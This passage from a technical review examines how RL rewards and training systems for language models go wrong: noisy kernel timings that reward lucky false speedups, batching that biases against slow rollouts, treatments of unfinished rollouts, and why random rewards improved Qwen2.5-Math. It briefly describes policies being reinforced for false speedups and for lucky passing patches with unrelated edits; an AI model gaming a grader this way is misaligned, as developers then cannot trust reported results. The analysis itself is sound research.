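| Average speedup over torch.compile | 1.25 | 2.11 |

(The speedups are geometric means over correct kernels.)

The milestone reward gives credit for beating torch.compile, so its lead in the third row is unsurprising. The last row is more surprising, because the model trained on milestones produced larger speedups than the model trained to maximize speedup, even though the milestones add no reward once a kernel is 5% faster than torch.compile.

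Dai and colleagues say that raw speedup suffers from outliers and favours easy kernels. Their experiment does not separate these two effects, and the second may matter more. They trained with PPO, which, unlike GRPO, doesn't rescale rewards within each task. If one task allows a tenfold speedup and another only 1.2-fold, the first can offer far more reward, so the policy learns mostly from tasks where large gains are easy. This would happen even with perfect timing. Their timing was also fairly careful, with dedicated GPUs, warm-up runs and averages of repeated measurements, so noise is less likely to explain the whole difference.

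The reported speedups probably also contain some selection error. Dai and colleagues counted the fastest solution the agent produced at any point for each task, so the optimizer's curse inflates both columns to some extent. This inflation is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 1.25 and 2.11.

Milestones limit how much reward a lucky timing can add, but each one is a sharp threshold, like a time limit, so a small amount of luck near it can add a whole point. If a kernel is exactly as fast as torch.compile and its measured time has a spread of 5%, it will appear at least 5% faster in about 15% of measurements. With a spread of 2%, this happens only 0.5% of the time.

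### Caps, logarithms and medians

Other kernel projects use different formulas. They can be compared by applying each to the earlier group of eight, in which two kernels are 1.5 times as fast as the reference and one ordinary kernel measures as ten times as fast by mistake. The table shows the advantages that GRPO would assign:

| Speed reward | Lucky kernel | Each genuine improvement | Each ordinary kernel |
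|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speedup | +2.64 | −0.26 | −0.43 |
| Squared logarithm, capped at a fourfold speedup | +2.63 | −0.19 | −0.45 |
| Logarithm | +2.57 | +0.02 | −0.52 |
| Share of time saved | +2.34 | +0.46 | −0.65 |
| Speedup capped at 1.5 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Milestones | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

(The milestone row assumes that ordinary PyTorch and torch.compile are equally fast on this task.)

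Only a low cap or milestones stop the lucky kernel from outranking the genuine improvements. They do this by giving all large speedups the same reward, so a real tenfold improvement would get no more than a 1.5-fold one.

Rewarding raw speedup can still work. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) gave each correct kernel 0.3 points plus its speedup, with no cap. On 100 tasks held back from training, the share with at least one correct kernel rose from 56% to 82%, and the average speedup of the best result rose from 0.53 to 1.10. That average uses the fastest of up to 128 kernels per task, so it overstates what a typical attempt achieves. The paper tested different weights for correctness and speed, but not a cap. Its method also rewards earlier turns for a lucky timing in a later one. The policy revises each kernel over four turns, and each turn earns its own score plus a discounted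 share of later scores, so a false speedup in the last turn adds 40% of its value to the third turn and 16% to the second.

The effect of *clipping* depends on where in the calculation it happens. Li and colleagues add a step intended to stop any single large reward from dominating. They justify a limit of 1.5 by noting that a 1.5-fold speedup over PyTorch is already substantial. But their formula first subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so it clips at 1.5 standard deviations rather than at a 1.5-fold speedup. GRPO then normalizes the clipped rewards again. If both normalizations use the same group, the second undoes nearly all the clipping. In the example, the lucky kernel's advantage falls only from 2.64 to 2.63.

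Logarithms compress large speedups. In *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026) reward the base-2 logarithm of the speedup, capped at a 16-fold speedup, which they say stabilizes training and keeps extreme values from dominating. The cap is too high to affect the tenfold error in the example. The logarithm also weakens the preference for variance but doesn't always remove it. The program that takes 5 or 15 seconds would earn as much on average as a steady program with a speedup of 1.15, whereas under the raw ratio it would earn as much as one with a speedup of 1.33.

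Mahmud and colleagues also penalize variance directly. They time each kernel five times and subtract half of its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the times divided by their mean, from the reward. A coefficient of 0.2 lowers the reward by 0.1 points, about as much as a 7% loss of speed does. This discourages unstable kernels, but if the instability comes from the machine, the penalty lowers a kernel's reward for variation it didn't cause.

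The *squared logarithm* comes from *AMDKernelVault* (2026), in which Liu, Huang and colleagues trained a model to write kernels for AMD's GPUs. Their speed reward for a speedup $s$ is $0.375\,(\log_2 s)^2$, capped at 1.5, which it reaches at a fourfold speedup. They intended this to reward real gains without letting noisy timings dominate, but squaring reverses much of the logarithm's compression. A fourfold speedup earns about 12 times as much as a 1.5-fold one, compared with 3.4 times under a plain logarithm. They do not divide advantages by the standard deviation. This omission changes the size of the updates in the example but not their signs. They rate training's sensitivity to the cap as "Low" in a qualitative summary and say that the cap protects later training from false speedups above 15-fold, but they give no scores for different caps.

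If the reference time is fixed, the average *share of time saved*, $(t_{\text{ref}}-t)/t_{\text{ref}}$, depends only on the program's average time, so this measure does not reward variance. It also can't exceed 1, however lucky the timing. *OptiML* (Bhattacharjee, Ping and colleagues, 2026) applies a further function that keeps the value between −1 and 1, and uses the result to guide a search for better kernels, not to train a model.

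*Medians* are computed from the measurements before any formula turns them into a reward. Li and colleagues report that the median of their seven averages was more stable than the mean, and Liu and colleagues use median times in their final evaluation. Neither group measured how much using medians improved the trained model. A median protects against occasional lucky runs, but it also ignores occasional slow ones. Suppose a program takes 8 seconds in 60% of runs and 20 seconds in the rest. Its median time is 8 seconds, so it looks faster than a program that always takes 10 seconds, even though its average time is 12.8 seconds.

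Among the projects described here, only the milestone reward has been compared with raw speedup in published results from trained models. The other choices are supported only by the reasons given for them and, in Liu and colleagues' case, by a qualitative rating.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also rely less on timing by including hardware counters in the reward, such as the number of instructions executed and the amount of data moved to and from memory. These counts generally depend less than running time on what else the machine is doing, but they are imperfect substitutes for speed. In one of the group's matrix multiplication results, the optimized kernel moved about 25% more data than the original and still ran 1.56 times as fast.

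## Training systems that learn more from quick attempts

Even if the grader is always right, the policy can't learn from a rollout that is never scored. Some rollouts take much longer than others because the policy writes more text or its programs run longer, and waiting for the slowest leaves expensive hardware idle. *Seer* (2025), which describes a faster training system, reports that the slowest rollouts can account for nearly half the time spent generating a batch. Many systems therefore update the policy before all the rollouts have finished, which leaves the slow ones out of the update.

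### A batch that closes early

Suppose a system launches 128 rollouts at once. Half take 10 seconds and half take 100, and the batch closes as soon as 64 have finished. It closes after 10 seconds with all the fast rollouts and none of the slow ones. If the system discards the unfinished rollouts and starts again, this happens in every batch, however good the slow rollouts would have been. *StaleFlow* (2026) describes this kind of cut-off as a way to raise throughput and notes that it filters out the longest rollouts.

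Slow rollouts can become less likely even when they are left out of every update. Suppose a policy has three kinds of solution and a separate parameter for each. Half of its solutions are slow and correct, a quarter are fast and correct, and a quarter are fast and wrong. The updates use only the fast solutions, and subtracting the mean score makes their advantages sum to zero. Each update therefore raises the parameter for fast correct solutions, lowers the one for fast wrong solutions by the same amount, and leaves the one for slow solutions unchanged. The fast correct solutions soon gain more probability than the fast wrong ones lose, and since probabilities must add up to one, the difference comes from the slow solutions. By the time 99% of fast solutions are correct, the slow ones have fallen from 50% of the total to 17%.

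### Machine learning agents that settled on fast programs

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to write programs for 12 Kaggle competitions. They chose competitions where the model could already produce a valid submission before this training. Each program trained its own predictive model, so running times ranged from under a second to several minutes.

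Each task had its own policy, trained using PPO with batches of 128. Training took one to three days on eight GPUs. A complete failure received −10 points, and a valid submission received its competition score. Programs that failed partway received a little credit for steps such as loading the data. A frozen copy of the original model inserted print statements into each program to detect those steps.

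On one task, predicting which requests for a free pizza on an online forum succeeded, the average running time of the policy's programs fell drastically during ordinary training. The policy settled on logistic regression, a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64. A slower random forest scored 0.65, so on this evidence the policy lost very little by choosing the faster method. A grid search, also slow, scored only 0.52, which would have been a good reason to abandon it.

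Yang and colleagues blame the training system. If the policy picks action $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$ and the action takes time $\Delta t_x$, they argue that a training period of length $T$ yields about

$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

samples of it. An action that takes ten times as long would then contribute a tenth as much to the gradient. Their remedy is to multiply each rollout's contribution by its duration, so that $\Delta t_x$ cancels:

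$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta t \cdot A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big]$$

In practice, they divide the durations by the batch average to keep the updates from becoming too large.

With these weights, the best solutions scored 3.85% higher on average than with ordinary PPO. In the paper's plotted example, the policy found gradient boosting, a slower method that scored 0.67, while logistic regression scored 0.62. Running times still fell during training, which the paper attributes to good programs generally being fast. The partial credit produced a much larger average gain of 22.06%.

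### Does the gradient really shrink with duration?

The formula fails for the simplest system, in which a single worker finishes each attempt before starting the next and sends every result to the learner, the part that updates the policy. If the policy chooses 10-second and 100-second programs equally often, 20 attempts contain about ten of each and take about 1,100 seconds. The formula gives 55 fast attempts and 5.5 slow ones in that time, which would be correct if the worker spent half its time on each kind. But the policy sets each kind's share of the attempts, so slow programs reduce the total number of samples without changing the proportion of each kind.

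Adding workers doesn't change this in the long run, provided the system keeps every result. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) uses such a system. Its workers add each completed episode to a persistent queue, from which the learner builds its batches. No worker has to wait for the slowest episode, and slow episodes still reach the learner eventually.

However, the early batches are biased toward fast attempts. If 128 workers begin together and each starts a new attempt whenever it finishes one, they complete about 128 fast attempts and no slow ones before 100 seconds have passed. The first two batches of 64 would therefore contain only fast attempts. The imbalance fades as slow attempts finish, and after 1,000 seconds fast attempts make up only about 52% of all completions, but the early updates have already changed the policy.

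*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that short rollouts tend to finish first and dominate the initial batches. Its training system can discard some of these early short rollouts and limit how many rollouts from each dataset run at once. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that learning from rollouts in order of arrival could create a false association between length and reward. Before the first update, its system generates several batches' worth of rollouts so that long ones have time to finish. It then sorts rollouts into bins by length and draws one from each bin for every batch. This ensures that every batch includes long rollouts, but it can overrepresent them. For example, if the longest of ten bins holds only 5% of the policy's rollouts, it still supplies 10% of the batch.

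A lasting bias against slow attempts therefore needs another cause, such as a time limit, a rule that discards old results, or a batch that closes early.

### When duration weights overcorrect

The algorithm in the appendix to Yang and colleagues' paper closes its batches early. It launches $m \times B$ attempts, updates the policy once $B$ have finished, then launches a fresh set. The batch of 128 that closes after 64 corresponds to $B = 64$ and $m = 2$. The paper lists $B = 128$ but no value for $m$. If $m$ were 1, the system would wait for every attempt and there would be no bias to correct.

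The appendix also contains a proof that duration weighting points the average update in the right direction. The proof is valid if an action's share of the observed samples is inversely proportional to its duration, but early closure does not generally produce those proportions. The table uses the same 128 attempts, half fast and half slow, with the slow ones finishing at slightly different times around 100 seconds. Correct weights would give slow attempts 50% of the update's total weight.

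| Batch closes after | Fast attempts | Slow attempts | Slow share, no weights | Slow share, duration weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 finish | 64 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 70 finish | 64 | 6 | 9% | 48% |
| 96 finish | 64 | 32 | 33% | 83% |
| 128 finish | 64 | 64 | 50% | 91% |

The weights are about right only if the batch closes after 70 attempts. If it closes after 64, the rollouts that need more weight are missing from the batch, so weighting can't correct for them. If it closes later than 70, the weights overcorrect. The right weight is one divided by the probability that an attempt finishes before the batch closes. That probability depends on the other attempts as well as the attempt's own duration.

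Weighting attempts by duration can overcorrect and make training reinforce a worse solution more strongly than a better one. Suppose three kinds of program are equally common and every attempt finishes. One takes 10 seconds and scores 0.75, another takes 100 seconds and scores 0.70, and the third takes 10 seconds and scores 0.30. The average score is 0.58, so the first two have advantages of +0.17 and +0.12. Multiplying these by duration gives the slow program seven times as strong a push as the better, fast one. Among programs with the same above-average score, the one that runs longest gets the strongest push, even if the extra time is wasted. A busy machine can also increase a program's weight by lengthening its measured time.

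The weights also magnify penalties. A program that crashes after 100 seconds counts ten times as much against the policy as one that crashes after 10 seconds, which may be another reason running times kept falling.

The 3.85% gain is weak evidence for the explanation behind the method. Each score is the best of 128 final samples, chosen by the same grader that supplied the training reward, so it is subject to the optimizer's curse. The weights could also have helped by making larger updates on slow programs, even if the system had not been missing any. A more direct test would be a run that waits for every program to finish. If running times fell just as far, early closure could not be the cause of the drop. Yang and colleagues reject waiting as impractical because hard problems can take days, but the one slow, high-scoring program whose running time they give took 115 seconds, so waiting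 may have been practical on some of these tasks.

### Three treatments of an unfinished rollout

When a rollout reaches a limit on time, length or number of steps, the system can score it zero, leave it out of the update, or let it finish. Suppose a group of eight contains three slow rollouts that would have been correct, two fast correct ones and three fast wrong ones. GRPO would assign these advantages:

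| Treatment of the slow rollouts | Slow correct | Fast correct | Fast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score zero | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Leave out | no update | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| Wait, or resume later | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |

Scoring unfinished rollouts as zero treats slow correct solutions like wrong ones. If a rollout would have succeeded with more time, its zero is a false negative. Slower rollouts are more likely to receive these false negatives, much as slow solutions are when a test suite has a time limit. The harm depends on how many unfinished rollouts would have succeeded.

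In Zhu and colleagues' work on repairing software builds, that share may have been small. Incomplete runs counted as failures, but when they tried an untrained model on all their problems, successful attempts averaged 12 turns, while failed ones often reached 30 and ran into the limit of 50. They also favoured speed by training only on the 2,469 cases whose first build took less than 100 seconds. A build in their full system averaged three minutes and occasionally took over an hour, so training left out the slowest projects.

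A gentler version of this treatment reduces the reward gradually as a rollout gets longer. *DAPO* (2025), the paper that introduced the relative of GRPO mentioned earlier, is the source of one such penalty, based on length in tokens. Golubev and colleagues adapted it to count steps. With a threshold of $L$ steps and a maximum of $M$, a rollout of $n$ steps beyond the threshold loses

$$\frac{n-L}{M-L}$$

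points. A correct patch that uses every available step therefore ends with a reward of 0, the same as a wrong patch submitted early. When they later doubled the maximum number of steps and the amount of text the model could handle, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 35.7% to 39.0% and attempts became considerably longer. Some of the new successes may have come from slower methods that the old limits had excluded, but the second stage also used harder problems and different training settings.

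*Leaving out the rollout* avoids punishing a solution for being slow. DAPO includes such a filter for responses that reach the maximum length. According to Gupta and Joshi, this masking helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long. This may be because a short limit interrupts many responses that would have been correct, while a long one mostly interrupts responses that would never have reached a correct answer.

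Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) extended the filter to a coding agent trained on about 4,500 repository tasks. The filter excludes from training any rollout that fills the model's context, reaches the maximum number of steps or runs for more than 20 minutes. In a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, this prevented or delayed a collapse in reward during training. The developers explain this more by lucky passes than by slow solutions. An agent may write a correct patch without realizing it, then keep editing unrelated files. If the code is graded at the cut-off and passes the tests, training reinforces the unrelated edits too. The comparison run apparently graded unfinished work, so the experiment does not show whether excluding that work is better than scoring it zero.

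DeepSWE also treats slow agents and slow tests differently. A rollout that runs out of time while the agent is working has no effect on the update, but a submitted patch scores zero if its tests take more than five minutes. The official benchmark allows 30 minutes for the tests.

Golubev and colleagues found a drawback to filtering out very long rollouts. In their setting, these often came from an agent stuck repeating the same actions. Leaving them out removed the examples that would have taught the policy to stop looping, and looping could become more common during training, though they give no figures for this. The two projects' reports are compatible because an unfinished rollout may be a loop, a lucky patch or a sound but slow solution, and a single rule for all of them will mishandle some.

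The table assumes that the filter removes unfinished rollouts before the system calculates the group's mean. If the system instead scores them zero, includes them in the mean and only then blocks their updates, the fast correct rollouts keep their advantage of +1.73 and the fast wrong ones keep −0.58. The remaining advantages no longer sum to zero, which directly lowers the probability of slow solutions in the simple model with separate parameters.

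### Resuming long rollouts without losing them again

Slow correct solutions earn as much reward as fast ones only if every rollout is allowed to finish. The simplest method is to wait for them all. *Seer* reports that many practitioners still prefer this because training then converges best and rewards stay stable. *DARTS* (2026) describes two less wasteful methods. One launches more tasks than it needs, moves any unfinished ones to a separate queue and runs them again together later. The other saves unfinished rollouts and continues them in later rounds, which *APRIL* (2025) calls active partial rollouts.

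DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's training system can also stop generation after any token, save its state, update the policy, and then resume each rollout. Older versions of the policy will have written the earlier parts of a resumed rollout, and an update based on this *stale* text may no longer suit the current policy. The system therefore limits how much stale text it uses and masks tokens that are too old, so the update ignores them. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes the same use of masking, which keeps the newer part of a long rollout instead of discarding it all.

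Rejecting whole rollouts for being stale can bring back the bias against slow ones. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling et al., 2026) separates the staleness that builds up while the policy is still writing a rollout from the staleness that builds up while the finished rollout waits for the learner. Suppose a long rollout was written evenly across nine versions of the policy and used immediately, so its tokens are four updates old on average. A short one was written by a single version and then waited for three updates. A rule that rejects the stalest rollout discards the long one, although only the short one waited. Long rollouts often come from harder problems, so such a rule may shift training towards short rollouts and easy problems.

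Staleness still harms training. When they trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics, early learning slowed as they admitted older rollouts, most clearly when rollouts could be up to eight updates old. Their method, PACE, discards rollouts only when more are waiting than the learner needs. It chooses which to discard using a score that counts waiting time in full but discounts the time spent writing if the updated policy would still assign similar probabilities to the text. If those probabilities have barely changed for the long rollout in the example, its score falls from 4 to nearly 0, and PACE discards the short one first.

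PACE's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 18.7% higher than training without a filter achieved in the same time. It also matched ordinary synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time. These gains come from the whole method, including the shorter queue, so they don't show how much the policy benefited from keeping its long rollouts.

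## What happens when reasoning models are trained on random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that a mathematics model gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500 after training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points after training on true ones. The paper calls a reward *spurious* when it carries little or no information about correctness. The gain is surprising because the biases described so far arise when a grader, or the system around it, favors some solutions over others. Random rewards favor none, so a policy should learn nothing from them. Other researchers have since offered competing explanations, and some doubt that the model became any better at mathematics.

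### Five rewards and ten models

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that specializes in mathematics. Shao and colleagues trained it with GRPO on a public collection of mathematics problems, with groups of 16 rollouts and no KL penalty, and changed only the reward:

| Reward | What earns a point | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | The correct answer | 29.1 |
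| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | The most common answer, on problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Nothing in particular (each rollout passes with a probability of 50%) | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

The model started at 49.4%, and the table gives its gains after 300 training steps. The ranking depends on when training stops. The run with format rewards led the run with random rewards by 71.4% to 65.0% after 150 steps, but trailed it by 63.2% to 70.8% after 300. Zhu and Kang found that some of the supposedly wrong answer keys were right, which makes the result for incorrect answers less surprising.

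Random rewards with pass probabilities of 70%, 30% and even 0.1% all led to gains of 15 to 20 points, although at different speeds. At 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups contain a pass, so on average about one of the 64 groups in each batch produced an update. When no rollout ever passed, the model did not change.

On newer problems the gains were much smaller. Random rewards raised the score on the 2024 AIME competition by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true rewards. On the 2025 problems, which appeared after the model's training data had been collected, true rewards had a clear lead, and every other reward changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the smaller changes could easily be due to chance.

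Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other models. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved with random rewards, but only after about 100 steps. For two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, the researchers claim clear gains only from the non-random rewards. Models from two other families, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo, mostly stayed flat or got worse with spurious rewards. Shao and colleagues then tried two published training methods that need very few or no correct answers, and again found strong gains on Qwen models but often none on other models.

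### Why a coin toss should teach nothing

A grader that passes every rollout with the same probability has a signal factor $J$ of zero, so the average update should also be zero. Random rewards shouldn't help even a fairly accurate model on average, because most of the answers they reward and most of those they penalize are correct.

Individual runs can still drift a long way, as Rad and colleagues' model predicts. In the simplest model of genetic drift, a variant's chance of eventually taking over equals its initial share. Suppose 65% of a policy's answers use a style that helps accuracy. Drift would make that style universal in 65% of runs and eliminate it in the other 35%. The average over many runs would not change, but someone who trained the model once would probably see an improvement. Four runs in a row would all improve about 18% of the time, so the improvement at all four pass probabilities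 is only modest evidence of anything beyond chance.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested whether the effect of random rewards depends on the training algorithm by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four algorithms. Two of them, RLOO and REBEL, stay close to the theoretical policy gradient. RLOO only compares each rollout's reward with the average for the rest of its group. The other two, PPO and GRPO, also clip their updates. Performance stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL but changed a lot under PPO and GRPO. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another.

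The opposite results from two seeds suggest random drift, but drift should also have moved RLOO's policy, since its updates are random too, unless its steps were smaller. Oertell and colleagues then gave GRPO a choice between two options with equal average rewards. Unlike the plain policy gradient, GRPO tended towards whichever option was more likely at the start. Dividing by the standard deviation cannot explain this tendency, because it rescales random advantages without changing their average of zero. Clipping is therefore the most likely cause.

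### How clipping can favour likely tokens

Clipping matters only when the system updates the policy more than once from the same rollouts. Shao and colleagues generated 1,024 rollouts at a time and made eight updates from them, each using 128 rollouts. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the rollouts. For each token, GRPO tracks the change with the ratio

$$u = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

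where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the token $y_t$. With a limit of 20%, the token contributes

$$\min\big(u\,A,\ \operatorname{clip}(u,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

to the quantity that training maximizes. The clip function replaces a ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and a ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. The effect under random rewards follows in four steps:

1. If the advantage $A$ is positive, the contribution stops growing when $u$ passes 1.2, so the update no longer pushes the token up.
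2. If $A$ is negative, the contribution stops growing when $u$ falls below 0.8, so the update no longer pushes the token down.
3. Random rewards push up and down equally hard on average. Between 0.8 and 1.2, the two cancel.
4. Above 1.2 only the downward pushes remain, and below 0.8 only the upward ones.

Write $\mu$ for the average size of the upward pushes, counting all other rollouts as zero. The average gradient for the token is then

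$$\mu\,\nabla_\theta u \times \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } u < 0.8 \\ \;\;\,0 & \text{if } 0.8 \le u \le 1.2 \\ -1 & \text{if } u > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

So a coin toss does have an average effect once clipping is active, which is to pull tokens back when they have moved too far. The pull treats likely and rare tokens differently because the limits are percentages of a token's old probability:

| Old probability | Lower limit | Upper limit | Logit change to reach lower limit | Logit change to reach upper limit |
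|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 | −0.98 | impossible |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.41 | +0.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.012 | −0.23 | +0.18 |

(A *logit* is the raw score that the network converts into a probability.)

A token with a probability of 0.85 can't reach its upper limit of 1.02, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The same is true of any token above about 0.83, so clipping can only raise the probability of such tokens. A token at 0.01 reaches its upper limit at 0.012, after a small change in its logit, and clipping then pulls it back. Random changes of equal size also take it to the upper limit sooner than to the lower one. On average, then, probability should move from rare tokens to likely ones, and the policy should repeat its most common behavior even more often. Shao and colleagues based this argument on a similar one in *DAPO*, which concerned true rewards.

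Their measurements fit the argument. The policy's average token probability rose during training on random rewards with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it. To test whether clipping also caused the gain in accuracy, they removed it in three ways: deleting it from the code, making each update use the whole batch, and generating smaller batches. The last two leave only one update per batch, so the ratio is always 1 and clipping never acts. Accuracy did not reliably improve over 650 training steps in any of the three cases.

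This test is weaker than it appears. The runs with one update per batch made an eighth as many updates, so their policies had less opportunity to change for any reason. The runs with clipping deleted from the code varied widely between random seeds, and some reached high accuracy.

### The evidence against clipping

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with the same model, group size, learning rate and clipping limit, and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy sometimes declined with clipping and often improved without it. Clipping was active on about 0.1% of tokens on average, or roughly four tokens in a rollout of 4,096, and on at most 0.2%.

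They also derived a bound on the size of the correction that clipping makes. With typical settings, the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large, so they conclude that clipping gives no meaningful learning signal.

The bound alone does not justify that conclusion. Under random rewards, the unclipped part has no consistent direction, so its cumulative effect over $n$ updates grows with $\sqrt n$, while the effect of a consistent pull grows with $n$. A pull one seventeenth the size of the noise would match the noise's cumulative effect after about $17^2$, or 290, updates, and Shao and colleagues' run made 2,400. This comparison overstates clipping's effect, because 17 is a lower bound and only part of the correction pulls consistently, but it shows that a small bias can matter in a long run.

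The training results are harder to dismiss, because if models often improve without clipping, then clipping is not necessary for the gain. Both groups had some successful unclipped runs, so their results are compatible and differ mainly in how often the runs succeeded. Neither group ran enough seeds to settle the matter. The first version of Shao and colleagues' paper left the exact mechanism to future work, but their February 2026 revision gave clipping a more central place.

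### Python code that nobody runs

If training amplifies the policy's habits, accuracy will rise only when those habits tend to produce correct answers. Shao and colleagues found such a habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, 65% of its answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model couldn't run the code and could only predict its output. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. After training on random rewards, 95.6% of answers contained code.

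This shift can explain about half the gain. If answers with and without code had kept their original accuracies, raising the share with code from 65% to 95.6% would have lifted the score from 49.4% to 59.5%, but the actual score was 70.8%. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15.0 points to 64.4%, somewhat more than the 10.1 points estimated from the shift.

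They also withheld the reward from any answer that contained Python. This removed the gain from the format reward. With the incorrect reward, the model still gained as much on MATH-500 but less on harder problems, so code doesn't fully explain the gains. The researchers mention less repetitive text as another helpful habit that training can strengthen.

The same account explains why other models did not benefit. Llama and the basic version of OLMo wrote no code. A fine-tuned version of OLMo wrote code in 98% of its answers, but its code answers were correct only 21% of the time, compared with 40% for its answers in words, so strengthening the habit would do harm. The format reward had made this model worse, but when Shao and colleagues added the no-Python rule to it, the model's score rose by 8.9 points.

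### Test problems the model had seen before

MATH-500 has been public for years, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have learned some of its problems by heart. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested this by giving models the first 60% of each problem's text and letting them continue. They counted how often the model reproduced the rest of the problem word for word:

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
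|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, but to only 2.0% of those in LiveMathBench, which was released after the model. The model had therefore very likely seen many of the MATH-500 problems before, probably with solutions.

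Wu and colleagues combine this finding with the clipping argument. If the model remembers an answer, each token in it already has a high probability, so clipping can raise that probability but never lower it. Random rewards would then bring out memorized answers. On unfamiliar problems, many tokens have probabilities near 0.5, where clipping rarely acts and favours neither direction.

To test this, they created problems that the model could not have seen, by having a program combine random numbers with basic arithmetic operations. They trained the model on 700 such problems and tested it on 300 others. Exact answers were often long decimals, so the true reward gave partial credit:

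$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right)$$

where $a$ is the model's answer and $b$ the correct one. An answer of 10.1 instead of 10 scores 0.945. With these rewards, accuracy improved steadily and eventually exceeded the untrained model's best score in 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most slight improvements on problems with five calculation steps. Even these gradually disappeared as problems approached ten steps. When Wu and colleagues rewarded only wrong answers, performance collapsed.

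The results show that random rewards do not improve every kind of mathematics, but they don't isolate the effect of memorization. The new problems also differ from MATH-500 in requiring long exact calculations, allowing little choice of method, and leaving less room for helpful habits such as planning a solution in code. Wu and colleagues changed the training problems along with the test. A cleaner experiment would train on the original problems with random rewards and test on new problems of the same kind. The AIME 2025 results come closest to this and support the contamination account, but 30 problems are too few to distinguish a small real gain from none.

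Shao and colleagues offer evidence against pure memorization. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered correctly when researchers changed the numbers in familiar benchmark problems, so it had learned a method and not just the original answers. But it stopped writing code when they retold the same problems as different stories. It may therefore have memorized how to solve problems worded in a certain way, which is between remembering answers and reasoning about new problems.

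*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the model's internals to try to locate the layers that switch it from reasoning to recall. It identifies two groups of layers, which it calls the Functional Anchor and the Structural Adapter. It counts a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but this could also happen because the model learned the answer format, started writing code, or got lucky. The study may show where the model changes, but with this definition it cannot independently establish that memorization is the cause.

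### A starting score that was too low

The gain also depends on how well the untrained model could already do. Shao and colleagues used Qwen's official system prompt, with which the untrained model answered 49.4% of complete MATH-500 problems correctly. Wu and colleagues tested the same untrained model without the official chat template, the fixed text that wraps each question, and it answered 63.8% correctly after seeing only the first 80% of each problem.

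Shao and colleagues found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could have a similar effect, greatly improving the untrained model. Their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports a 19.4-point gain from one such prompt. Added to a starting score of 49.4%, this gives 68.8%, only two points below the result of training on random rewards. That gap is about one standard error for a score near 70% on 500 problems.

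Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared the scores these papers reported for models before training with Qwen's official figures and with standardized tests from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). Most of the papers reported starting scores that were far too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when tested properly. Chandak and colleagues suggest that training mainly taught the models to cope with the test's format, which better prompts, answer parsing or sampling settings could have achieved without training.

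Some of the official scores come from prompts that include worked examples, and Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that comparing these with scores from prompts without them is not fully fair. They reply that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt, which works without any training. In the replication by Wu and colleagues, most of the apparent gain on MATH-500 only brought the model up to the score it could already reach without the template.

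Qwen Pilot (2026), from a team at Alibaba, the model's developer, adds further support. It reports that training is less stable when prompts ask for the label "Answer:" instead of the box the model normally uses for its results before training.

The low starting score changes how the gain should be interpreted, but it doesn't explain why random rewards produced a gain, since they contain no information about the required format or about mathematics. If the policy learned the format, clipping or chance still had to push it that way. Either could plausibly do so, because a model that already uses the right format most of the time needs only to become more consistent.

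### Model strength and falling entropy

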